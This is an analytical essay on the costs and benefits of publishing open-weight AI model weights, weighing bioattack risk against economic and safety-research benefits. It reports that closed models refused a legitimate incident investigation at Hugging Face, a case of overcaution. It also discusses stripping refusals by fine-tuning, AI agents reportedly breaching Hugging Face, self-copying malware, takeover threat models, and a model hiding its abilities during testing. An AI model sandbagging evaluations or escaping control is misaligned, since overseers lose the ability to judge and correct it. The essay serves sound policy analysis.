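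Extreme losses can also matter when their probabilities are not especially small. Quiggin (2017) found that most of the social cost of carbon emissions comes from the possibility that the climate is unusually sensitive to carbon dioxide, even after leaving out heavy tails, unlimited losses and outcomes with a probability of 1% or less.

### Should very small probabilities count at all?

Some philosophers think expected value is a poor guide to decisions when a probability is tiny. In Nick Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", an unarmed stranger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. Pascal is almost certain the man is lying. But however small a chance he gives the promise, the stranger can offer a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

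Bradley Monton proposes treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero, but it is difficult to choose the threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, while Monton suggests about one in two quadrillion. The result can also depend on how an analyst divides up time. A 1% yearly chance of an epidemic is about 1 in 36,500 each day, so someone who applied Buffon's threshold to each day separately would never take precautions against an epidemic that has a 63% chance of happening within a century.

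*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, shows that every way of valuing small chances of enormous outcomes has unpalatable implications. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each swap looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the person has only about a 2 in 10^22 chance of living any longer.

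Someone who accepts every exchange is "reckless", in Beckstead and Thomas's terms, because they give up a sure thing for almost no chance of an enormous gain. Someone who stops at some point is "timid", because they refuse a vastly better prize to avoid a tiny increase in risk. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that we should accept the reckless answer, which philosophers call fanatical. Refusing it can make a choice depend on distant events that the choice doesn't affect, including how well life went in ancient Egypt. Counting d deaths as d^1.2 had a similar problem, since an epidemic abroad changed the value of saving a driver. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) instead treats decision theory as a tool that fails when values are huge,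 and that people can then reasonably set aside. According to a *Summary* of one of his papers, Christian Tarsney recommends a position that requires neither the fanatical answer nor its opposite.

Most of this dispute does not affect the ordinary estimates of epidemic risk, because yearly chances of 0.1% to 1% are at least ten times as high as even Buffon's threshold. *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (Quiggin, 2018) notes that people insure themselves against car crashes and early death, though each has a probability below 5% in any given year. It would be strange for a government to ignore a danger to millions of people at odds that its citizens take seriously when buying insurance.

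The expected deaths from an epidemic that killed everyone depend heavily on the assumed curve. If the Pareto illustration held all the way to 8 billion deaths, about 0.11% of epidemics would reach that size, which gives a yearly chance of about 1 in 85,000. That would add about 94,000 expected deaths a year. A lognormal curve fitted to Righetti's range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths gives a yearly chance of less than one in a trillion, which adds less than one expected death per century. We have no observations to determine which curve is right at that size, and either could be badly wrong. An analyst who includes extinction in the estimate can therefore get almost any total by choosing a curve. It is better to give the expected deaths from smaller epidemics first, then show separately how much extinction would add under each assumption.

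### The same dangers under each rule

Suppose a government can eliminate either a certain loss of 14,000 lives a year or a 1% yearly chance of 1.4 million deaths, at the same cost. The table shows how bad the 1% risk is under each rule, as a multiple of the certain loss. The last column does the same for a 1 in 570,000 yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people, which also has about 14,000 expected deaths a year.

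| Rule | 1% chance of 1.4 million deaths | 1 in 570,000 chance of 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Count expected deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Count d deaths as d^1.2 (averse to catastrophe) | 2.5 | 14 |
| Count d deaths as d^0.84 (accepting of catastrophe) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Buchak's theory with r(p) = p² | 2 | 2 |
| Look only at the worst case | 100 | 570,000 |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 0 |
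| Ignore chances below one in two quadrillion | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid ruin first | 1 | Prevent at almost any cost |

The exponent of 0.84 comes from a survey on road accidents that Rheinberger and Treich describe, so applying it to millions of deaths is a large extrapolation. The exponent of 1.2 is only an illustration. The table counts only deaths. Including the collapse of institutions or the loss of future generations would raise the figures for the larger disasters, especially extinction.

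For the 1% danger, every rule except the one that considers only the worst case gives a result between about 0.5 and 2.5 times the expected value. The choice of rule therefore matters much less than the forecasters' disagreement about the probability. It also would not reverse the earlier ranking of epidemics above AI-related cybercrime. At $8.75 million per death, the yearly losses from that cybercrime are equivalent to about 1,500 deaths. The added epidemic risk is 15 times as bad as that at expected value, and still more than four times as bad under the exponent of 0.84.

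Depending on the rule, preventing extinction gets anything from no priority to absolute priority, so people who agree on every probability could still disagree completely about how much to sacrifice for it.

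## What one more release adds, and how much safeguards remove

Whichever rule a planner uses to weigh a catastrophe, a decision about one model depends on how much that model changes the danger. Righetti's estimate of 12,000 added deaths a year is for AI of a certain ability, whoever makes it. A company publishing such a model can't attribute all those deaths to its own release, because attackers may already have an equally capable model.

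### What to compare a release with

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, measure the marginal risk of open models against closed models or older technology such as web search. They ask analysts to work through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would attack, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
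3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence that open models raise the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the increase.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. One of the six showed that an open language model could give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but people could already find such information on the internet. The researchers did find a considerable marginal risk from faked sexual images, because open image generators let people without expertise make pictures of a particular person far more easily than Photoshop did. Their doubts about biology concern the models of 2023, so their method is now more useful than their conclusion about biology.

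The result depends heavily on what the analyst assumes attackers would otherwise have. In Righetti's scenario, expected deaths are 2,000 a year without AI and 14,000 once a capable model is public. The table's other two totals are invented.

| What attackers have without the release | Expected deaths a year | Deaths the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI that helps them | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Closed models with safeguards | 5,000 | 9,000 |
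| Slightly weaker open models | 13,500 | 500 |

Two people who agree on the facts could still give figures 24 times apart, because they compare the release with different baselines. Comparing it with a world without AI, as Righetti does, indicates how dangerous the technology is. Comparing it with safeguarded closed models, as Greenblatt does, indicates what a general policy of keeping weights private would achieve. A company that compares its model with the open models already available learns what its own decision would change, provided that those models are the only alternative.

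Each comparison can be wrong. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since their safeguards also fail. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so a release could also make the closed models more dangerous. Tse and colleagues add that a comparison on the day of release cannot determine how much harm will follow, because others may later make the model more capable or less safe.

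### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made the most thorough public comparison of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made the most dangerous version of the model they could by removing its refusals, giving it web access and training it further on biology. They assumed an attacker with expert knowledge and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI did not publish the altered version. Developers of open models had usually tested how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which is little evidence of what an attacker could do after altering it.

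OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, that had been altered so that it did not refuse requests with a version of o3, one of its closed models, that also did not refuse. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss was one point ahead on one and behind on the others. On four further tests by SecureBio, the two did about equally well on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach that level either.

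The altered gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model, often by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about three to five points above a DeepSeek model with web access. On most of OpenAI's tests, however, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the extra training. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase what open models could do in biology but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

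That conclusion seems reasonable for August 2025, though the study could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI gave only its own model the extra training, and the rival models would probably have improved with it too, so the comparison exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. But the training data were limited and the tools simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model than OpenAI did.

Comparing gpt-oss with o3 also favoured release. Few attackers could use a version of o3 that never refused, so using it as the baseline assumes that they can get past a closed model's safeguards. If they can't, gpt-oss added more than the comparison suggests. By then o3 was also no longer OpenAI's most worrying model, since the company had begun treating its newer ChatGPT Agent as High in biology the month before.

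Few developers test their open models nearly as carefully. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the testing standards they propose, and most met none.

### How close open models have come

Open models have improved a great deal since then. On cyberattack tasks, they trailed closed models by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, but GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro are only 4 to 7 months behind, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found a similar gap. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release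 in June 2026, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. It rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability level with that of a closed model only four months older.

Most of these measurements do not cover biology. The non-profit SaferAI included biology in its tests of GLM-5.2 and found the model a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses.

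Stronger open models soon followed. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few individuals own hardware that could run it, but Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, is about a ninth of that size. A coding leaderboard is poor evidence about ability in biology, but open models catch up so quickly in other fields that it would be unwise to expect a much longer delay in biology.

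If open models trail by about six months in biology too, one as useful to skilled attackers as Anthropic's June 2026 model, Mythos 5, would arrive around the end of 2026. This is an extrapolation, since nobody has shown that the gap is the same in biology.

An estimate of the danger from an open model should assume that attackers will use it without safeguards. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, said in an interview that her team tested several open-weight models in 2026 and found that they were comparable in ability to frontier models and that their safeguards were trivial and cheap to remove. Safeguards left in place may still deter casual users, but they are weak in open models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested how often 52 models refused dangerous biology questions. The most cautious models refused almost all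 of them, and no open-weight model came close to that rate.

Information is only a small part of what an attacker needs, so Guerra does not conclude that an attack is now easy. In August she told Axios that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology (Axios, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). The trials with novices also give reason to doubt that a model's test scores carry over to the laboratory.

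### When many developers release equivalent models

Suppose ten developers each have a model that would add 12,000 expected deaths a year if it were the only one available. If all ten publish, attackers gain almost nothing from having ten models instead of one, so the total is still about 12,000. Each developer can truthfully say that its release adds almost nothing to the risk from the other nine. The ten marginal risks add up to roughly zero, even though the ten releases together cause about 12,000 expected deaths a year.

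The argument that others will publish anyway is weaker if a developer isn't sure that they will. If each of the other nine has an independent probability q of publishing, the release adds on average:

12,000 × (1 − q)⁹ expected deaths a year

If q is 50%, the result is about 23 deaths a year. If q is 10%, it is about 4,600, even though there is a 61% chance that at least one of the others will publish. A developer therefore needs strong evidence about its competitors before it can dismiss its own contribution. The developers' decisions may also affect one another. If one release leads competitors to publish too, the first developer's decision has a larger effect than the formula implies.

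A series of small increases in risk can add up to a large one even if every release passes a test of marginal risk. Suppose the test allows a new model to be up to 5% more dangerous than existing open models. If each release raises the danger by 3%, every one passes, but after 24 releases the danger has doubled. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend judging absolute risk as well as marginal risk. To do so, a developer would compare a new model with a fixed reference point, such as the risk before any capable open model existed.

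There are several ways to divide responsibility for the 12,000 deaths.

Assigning the whole amount to the first developer to reach a new level of ability places responsibility where it can still affect the decision to release, before any equivalent model is public. But it encourages other developers to wait and publish second, when they would be assigned nothing. Developers would also argue about where one level ends and the next begins, since abilities improve gradually.

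**Whoever brings the date forward.** If an equivalent open model would have appeared four months later anyway, the first release adds four months of danger:

12,000 × 4 ÷ 12 = 4,000 expected deaths

This measure best describes what one company's decision changes, but it can leave most of the harm unassigned. If the danger amounts to 12,000 expected deaths a year and ten developers are ready to publish at monthly intervals, the first release brings the danger forward by one month and is assigned 1,000 expected deaths. The other nine releases are assigned none, even though the danger continues at 12,000 deaths a year.

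If responsibility is split equally, each of the ten developers is responsible for 1,200 of the 12,000 deaths a year. This is also each developer's Shapley value, a term from game theory for its average contribution over every possible order of release. But the shares don't measure the effect of any one developer's decision. A developer who withdraws when nine others have published prevents no deaths. With a hundred developers, each share would fall to 120, but the total would still be 12,000.

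A government that can restrict all ten models should compare the full 12,000 with their combined benefits, rather than use any of these shares, because its decision affects the whole total. A single company that counts only the harm its model adds beyond what nine equivalent models already cause should likewise count only the benefit its model adds beyond what those nine already provide.

Restrictions on release work only if they cover nearly every developer. If nine developers hold back and the tenth publishes, the nine have at best delayed the danger. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that British and American government bodies recognise limits on releasing frontier models as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for imposing them. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can show that coordination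 is needed but cannot bring it about.

Delaying a release still has some value. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released them after testing with vetted security partners. If a model added 12,000 expected deaths a year, a two-week delay would avoid about 460 of them. The delay might be more valuable in cybersecurity than in biology, because companies can fix some security flaws within two weeks but nobody can build a vaccine factory that quickly.

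### Filtering what a model learns

Developers can also make the released model less useful to attackers by removing documents that contain dangerous knowledge from its training data, to try to keep the model from learning it. Training a model to refuse leaves that knowledge in place, which helps explain why people can undo the refusals so easily.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their two-stage filter used a list of keywords to pick out documents that might be relevant, then a small AI model to decide which of those to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A cruder version removed every document the keywords picked out, which was about 8% of the main training documents.

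The filtered models did no better than chance when completing answers to questions about dangerous biology, and filtering did not measurably reduce their general abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. This largely failed, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had been enough to defeat earlier protections.

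O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their models were much weaker than current ones, and that they measured knowledge with questions, not laboratory work. They also say that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, although collecting suitable training text may be a larger obstacle for an attacker than running the training. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies. They reply that a person who can find the information may not need the model, but this is only partly reassuring, because a novice may find a document and not understand it.

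OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous text from gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half, but gpt-oss did as well on biology as a similar model without that cut, possibly because a model can still learn a fact from half the documents that contain it. Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of the filtering matter, and say that companies publish too little about their methods for a proper comparison. In the studies they review, filtering works better for whole areas of science than for narrow topics or for general behaviour such as rudeness.

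Filtering virology out of the training data also makes a model less useful to legitimate users, such as people developing vaccines. And filtering protects society only if other developers do it too. If one of the ten equivalent models is trained on unfiltered data, an attacker can use that one, and filtering the other nine removes almost none of the danger.

### Safeguards outside the model

Screening orders for synthetic DNA works the same way whichever AI model an attacker uses. In Righetti's formula, screening lowers O, operational success. Righetti's estimates of O already include some checks by suppliers, so an analyst should count only the effect of improvements on current practice. The forecasters who expected two safeguards to remove most of the risk added by AI assumed that the law would require screening.

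Detecting an outbreak sooner lowers both the chance of take-off (E) and the number of deaths (D). If infections grow by 10% a day, starting control two weeks earlier reduces the number of people infected when control starts by a factor of 1.1¹⁴, or about 3.8. At 15% a day, the factor is about 7. Faster vaccine production mainly lowers D.

RAND's strategy for preventing a pandemic-scale attack is to restrict information, control materials, detect misuse early, and be able to respond quickly and identify the attacker. The threat of being identified should lower R, the attempt rate, if attackers fear punishment. Guerra thinks this threat would matter most against state weapons programmes, which model safeguards would barely slow down. Righetti's estimate excludes states, so it does not capture that benefit.

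The next table starts from Righetti's figures and gives each measure an assumed effectiveness of 50%, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

| Measure | Expected deaths without AI | Expected deaths with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Filtering that removes half of what AI adds | 2,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Screening that halves operational success | 1,000 | 7,000 | 6,000 |
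| Outbreak response that halves deaths per epidemic | 1,000 | 7,000 | 6,000 |
| All of them | 500 | 2,000 | 1,500 |

Each measure alone cuts the deaths AI adds by the same amount, but screening and outbreak response also reduce the danger that exists without AI. With all the measures in place, expected deaths with AI fall to the level Righetti estimates for a world without it. The calculation assumes that the measures work independently, that attackers don't adapt, and that every equivalent model has filtered training data.

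Some of these protections end when a developer publishes the weights, and others don't.

| Safeguard | Quantity it lowers | After the weights are public | If attackers use another developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring users and closing accounts | L and R | Stops working on private copies | No protection |
| Training the model to refuse | L | Attackers can remove it cheaply | No protection |
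| Filtering training data | L | Continues, though tested mainly on small models | No protection |
| Screening DNA orders | O | Continues | Continues |
| Detecting and containing outbreaks | E and D | Continues | Continues |
| Identifying attackers | R | Continues | Continues |

Casper and colleagues also recommend staged release, in which a developer gives a limited group access before publishing the weights. This lets the developer discover unexpected uses while it can still change the model or cancel the release.

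The last three safeguards in the table take governments and companies years to build and can fail in ways unrelated to AI. A developer deciding today should therefore count only the screening and outbreak response that exist or will exist soon after release, not those that governments have only promised. If open models stay about six months behind closed ones, governments have about six months to strengthen these defences after a closed model first shows a dangerous ability.

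## The benefits of open weights and the break-even point

Publishing a dangerous model's weights might still do more good than harm. Supporters credit open weights with many benefits, but economists have estimated the monetary value of only a few. Some of these benefits come from the model existing, and users would still get them if the developer sold access and kept the weights private, so only the remaining benefits count in favour of publishing.

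### What supporters claim, and the replies

The fullest recent statement of the case for open weights is *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that Microsoft, Nvidia and others released in July. Nvidia's original copy lists 25 signatories, and by 3 August there were more than 270. They argue that start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one themselves or paying top prices for every task, and that organisations running a model on their own machines keep control of their data and don't depend on one supplier. They also argue that competition among suppliers lowers prices, and that outside researchers can look for a model's flaws and develop protections. Finally, they say that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability.

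Research on closed models has become harder as companies have grown more secretive. Outsiders no longer even know how many parameters the leading closed models have, according to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI.

Many of the signatories would profit from cheap models, since Nvidia sells the chips that run them and Microsoft rents out computing power. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, accuses them of wanting everyone's products but their own to become cheap. He also objects that their safety arguments come from open-source software and mostly don't apply to weights. A programmer can read source code, find a mistake and publish a fix, but nobody can read billions of weights like that. This is a good reply to the claim that openness makes models safer by default, but a weaker one to the claim about research, because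 some experiments on a model's internal workings require the weights.

In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi also criticizes the signatories' motives but thinks there are important arguments on their side. A variety of models may prevent a single way of thinking from taking over, and models that run on people's own devices help protect privacy.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed, despite selling mostly closed models, but Anthropic did not. In a reply published by Anthropic, Amodei denied that the company had ever sought a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control, and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He also opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese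 open models, because legitimate businesses are not the ones likely to misuse them. Such a ban would end those businesses' savings without keeping the weights from attackers.

He disagrees mainly about defence. He fears that in biology, capable models could let attackers work quickly with widely available materials, while defenders would need years to make and distribute a vaccine even in the best case. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thinks the tests should settle whether open models are more dangerous. But tests measure capability rather than risk, and they can't measure the benefits of a release. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this dispute too.

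### The attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence for the defensive benefit comes from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reconstruct the break-in from a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried closed models, but that their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

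Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so no passwords or attack data left the company. The analysis took hours, and Hugging Face says it would usually take days. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack and investigating it with open models when OpenAI's staff contacted it.

Some of this benefit doesn't depend on open weights. Anthropic or OpenAI could approve investigators in advance and give them a version with fewer restrictions, and Hugging Face itself says that the episode is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. But investigators with approved access would still have had to send sensitive data to another company during the attack, so the privacy benefit is harder to replace than the lack of refusals.

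The case is weak evidence about biology, where defenders can't respond nearly as fast. Closed models may also refuse legitimate questions from vaccine researchers, but unlike Hugging Face's staff, those researchers usually have time to apply for approved access.

### What open models are worth

Most large estimates of AI's economic value cover models in general, not open-weight models specifically. One survey-based estimate is that consumers get $97 billion in benefits from chatbots such as ChatGPT, beyond what they pay. Most of that would remain if every developer kept its weights private, because ChatGPT is a closed product. Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* (2025) promotes the finding that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much without open-source software. That figure is about software, not AI weights, and Nagle's *Open Source AI is Transforming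 the Economy* (2025) notes that Meta commissioned the study.

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) provides the best estimate of what openness itself adds. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models and handles just under 1% of the market. In the summer of 2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. Competition explains much of the gap. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, an open model, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5.

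Nagle and Yue first asked how much more users of open models would pay if they had to switch to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good. They estimated the increase at 1.0% to 3.5% of all spending, or $350 million to $1.23 billion a year across the whole market. The amount is small because few people used open models and some closed models were also cheap.

They then estimated how much users of closed models would save by switching whenever an open model was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. Their preferred estimate is $24.8 billion a year, within a range of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion. These are potential savings, and customers may have good reasons to stay with closed models, such as reliability. The estimate also leaves out the cost of switching, as MIT Sloan points out. Some customers could also save money by moving to a newer closed model.

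A lower price is partly a transfer from AI companies to their customers, so the world as a whole gains less than the customers do. But customers also buy more when prices fall. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate a short-run price elasticity just above one, meaning that a 1% price cut raises usage by slightly more than 1%. With an elasticity of exactly one, total spending stays the same. A 71% price cut across the $35.1 billion market that Nagle and Yue assume would then benefit customers by:

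$35.1 billion × ln(1 ÷ 0.29) ≈ $43 billion a year

If the lower price equals the cost of running the closed models, AI companies would lose about $25 billion in profit, leaving a net gain of about $18 billion. This is a rough check, because an elasticity estimated from ordinary price changes may not apply to such a large cut.

Prices have also changed since 2025. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost 90% less than closed ones of similar ability, but the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz calculated in mid-2026 that the median leading open model was only about 15% cheaper than GPT-5.2. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz says he thinks Kimi K3 costs too much to replace the smaller, cheaper open models. The price advantage may therefore be smallest for the most capable open models, which are also the most likely to help an attacker.

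These estimates leave out the benefits of adapting models or running them privately, the knowledge that spreads between developers, and the pressure that open models put on closed models' prices. Nagle and Yue think the omitted benefits, which nobody has quantified, could exceed those they measured.

Developers' willingness to publish weights cannot replace an estimate of the public benefit. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate that the short-term benefits of openness to a developer cover less than half its costs, so developers who publish must expect a longer-term return. That return may have little to do with the public benefit, and developers' decisions to publish leave out the cost of an epidemic because they do not bear it.

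### The break-even calculation

Greenblatt values the 100,000 deaths a year that he expects from open weights at $1 million to $10 million each. World output is about $110 trillion a year, so the gain from openness alone would have to be at least:

100,000 × $1 million ÷ $110 trillion ≈ 0.09% of world output

100,000 × $10 million ÷ $110 trillion ≈ 0.9% of world output

Greenblatt rounds this to between 0.1% and 1% and doubts that the ordinary benefits of openness are that large. The next table compares several estimates of harm with the two figures from Nagle and Yue. The second row uses the rough conversion of Righetti's result from medians to means, which gave about 50,000 added deaths a year.

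| Estimate of harm | Cost per year | Share of world output | Multiple of the highest estimate of current savings ($1.23 billion) | Multiple of the possible savings ($24.8 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, $10 million a life | $1 trillion | 0.9% | 810 | 40 |
| Righetti, using means | $440 billion | 0.4% | 360 | 18 |
| Greenblatt, $1 million a life | $100 billion | 0.09% | 81 | 4 |
| Righetti, as published | $100 billion | 0.09% | 81 | 4 |
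| A tenth of Righetti's estimate | $10 billion | 0.009% | 8 | 0.4 |

The measured savings are too small to justify release in any row, and the possible savings exceed the harm only in the last row. However, Righetti's figures include harm that would occur even if companies kept their weights private.

The market has probably grown since 2025, which strengthens the case for openness. If open models could still save customers 71% of their spending, the possible savings would reach $100 billion a year once the market grew to about $142 billion, four times its assumed size in 2025. But if they saved only 3.5%, the top of the range for current users, the market would have to grow to about $2.9 trillion to produce the same savings.

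Health benefits can be weighed against bioattack deaths directly, in lives. About 60 million people die each year, so open weights would offset Righetti's figure of 12,000 added deaths if they sped up medicine enough to prevent 0.02% of all deaths. Offsetting Greenblatt's 100,000 would require about 0.17%. Neither is far-fetched for a technology that might transform medical research, but the lives saved count in favour of publishing the weights only if hospitals and laboratories could not get the same help from a closed model.

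### Greenblatt's case for release

Greenblatt nevertheless thinks publishing models at this level probably does more good than harm, because of the much larger danger of an AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and seize power. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average.

Open weights could reduce this danger in two ways. Safety researchers outside the AI companies can retrain an open model, study a version that doesn't refuse requests, and examine its internal workings. Open models also make more people aware of what AI can do, which could lead to better precautions. Greenblatt does not estimate how large the reduction would be.

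The reduction could be very small and still be enough. If 20% of 8 billion people are expected to die, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. To offset 100,000 deaths, a year of open releases would have to remove:

100,000 ÷ 1.6 billion = 1/16,000 of the danger

The table repeats the calculation for readers who think takeover is less likely or less deadly.

| Expected share of humanity killed by advanced AI | Expected deaths | Reduction needed to offset 100,000 deaths | Reduction needed to offset 12,000 deaths |
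|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Greenblatt) | 1.6 billion | 1 part in 16,000 | 1 part in 130,000 |
| 2% | 160 million | 1 part in 1,600 | 1 part in 13,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1 part in 80 | 1 part in 670 |

Open weights need to help only slightly to break even under the first row's assumptions, but they would need to have a substantial effect on safety research under the last row's.

Greenblatt does not campaign for release. He describes release as accepting "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. He thinks a company that published such a model would be acting unilaterally and aggressively, unless an impartial and legitimate third party had made the decision. But he thinks people mainly worried about takeover should not campaign against release, partly because open models are popular and opposing them is politically damaging. He expects companies that publish to test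 their models properly, remove virology from the training data, and lobby for better screening of DNA orders.

He would probably oppose open weights once models could significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. He thinks release would probably also be bad once models could greatly speed up the development of new biological weapons, though he is less sure of this. He set these limits in 2025. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that researchers have since built a prototype computer virus that runs open-weight models on the machines it infects. Models may therefore be close to the limit on self-copying.

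### Objections to the case

One commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and had mostly worked with models of 8 billion to 32 billion parameters, which are cheaper to run. If so, developers could publish small models and keep the largest closed with little loss to researchers. Small models would become dangerous later than large ones, and removing biology from their training data would affect fewer customers, since those who wanted that knowledge would already be using a larger model.

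Greenblatt replied that large open models should become more useful to researchers as the tools for studying them improve. He conceded that further open models might matter very little, but saw some chance that they would matter a lot. Another reply was that researchers do use models with 70 billion parameters, which can come close to the frontier. The objection still weakens the case for publishing the very largest models, because the main benefit depends on future research while the added danger begins at release.

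The argument about public awareness seems weaker still, because awareness has grown without open weights. Most people know AI through closed products such as ChatGPT, and the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own models carried out, drew wide attention to the dangers of AI. Open weights may still raise awareness somewhat, for instance by letting independent researchers demonstrate a danger that a company would prefer not to publicize.

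Release could also make a takeover more likely. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights help researchers elsewhere build more capable models, which he thinks is probably bad. He speculates that open weights might also slow progress by reducing the largest companies' profits. One commenter worried that a model might hide its abilities during testing and that its developer might then release it, believing it was harmless. The model could then spread copies of itself that nobody could recall.

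Because the possible death toll is so large, even slight doubt about the direction of the effect matters. Suppose a year of open releases either lowers or raises the expected share of humanity killed by 0.01 percentage points, which is 800,000 expected deaths. If p is the probability that it lowers the danger, the expected number of lives saved is:

p × 800,000 − (1 − p) × 800,000 = 800,000 × (2p − 1)

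This exceeds 100,000 only if p is above about 56%. At 55% release would be a mistake, while at 60% it would prevent 60,000 more deaths than it caused. Few people can estimate p precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

Greenblatt's argument thus weighs one uncertain catastrophic risk against another, and the estimate of the larger one, AI takeover, rests on less evidence. Righetti could at least draw on past epidemics, terrorist plots and laboratory trials. Nobody has observed an AI takeover or measured how much outside research reduces the chance of one. This lack of evidence doesn't justify treating the danger as zero, but it makes a small net benefit a poor reason to accept deaths that are themselves hard to estimate.

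Companies could obtain much of the research benefit without publishing weights by letting outside researchers retrain their models and inspect the models' internal workings under supervision. Greenblatt agrees that better access would make open weights substantially less valuable. Suppose publishing would save 800,000 expected lives a year through research, and supervised access could provide 90% of that benefit. Publishing would then save only 80,000 more, fewer than the 100,000 people it would be expected to kill.

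With supervised access, unlike with open weights, the company decides who can study the model. It has little reason to admit the critics most likely to find something embarrassing, and it can withdraw permission at any time. For supervised access to replace open weights, someone other than the company would probably have to choose the researchers and guarantee their right to publish.

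## Turning an estimate into a release decision

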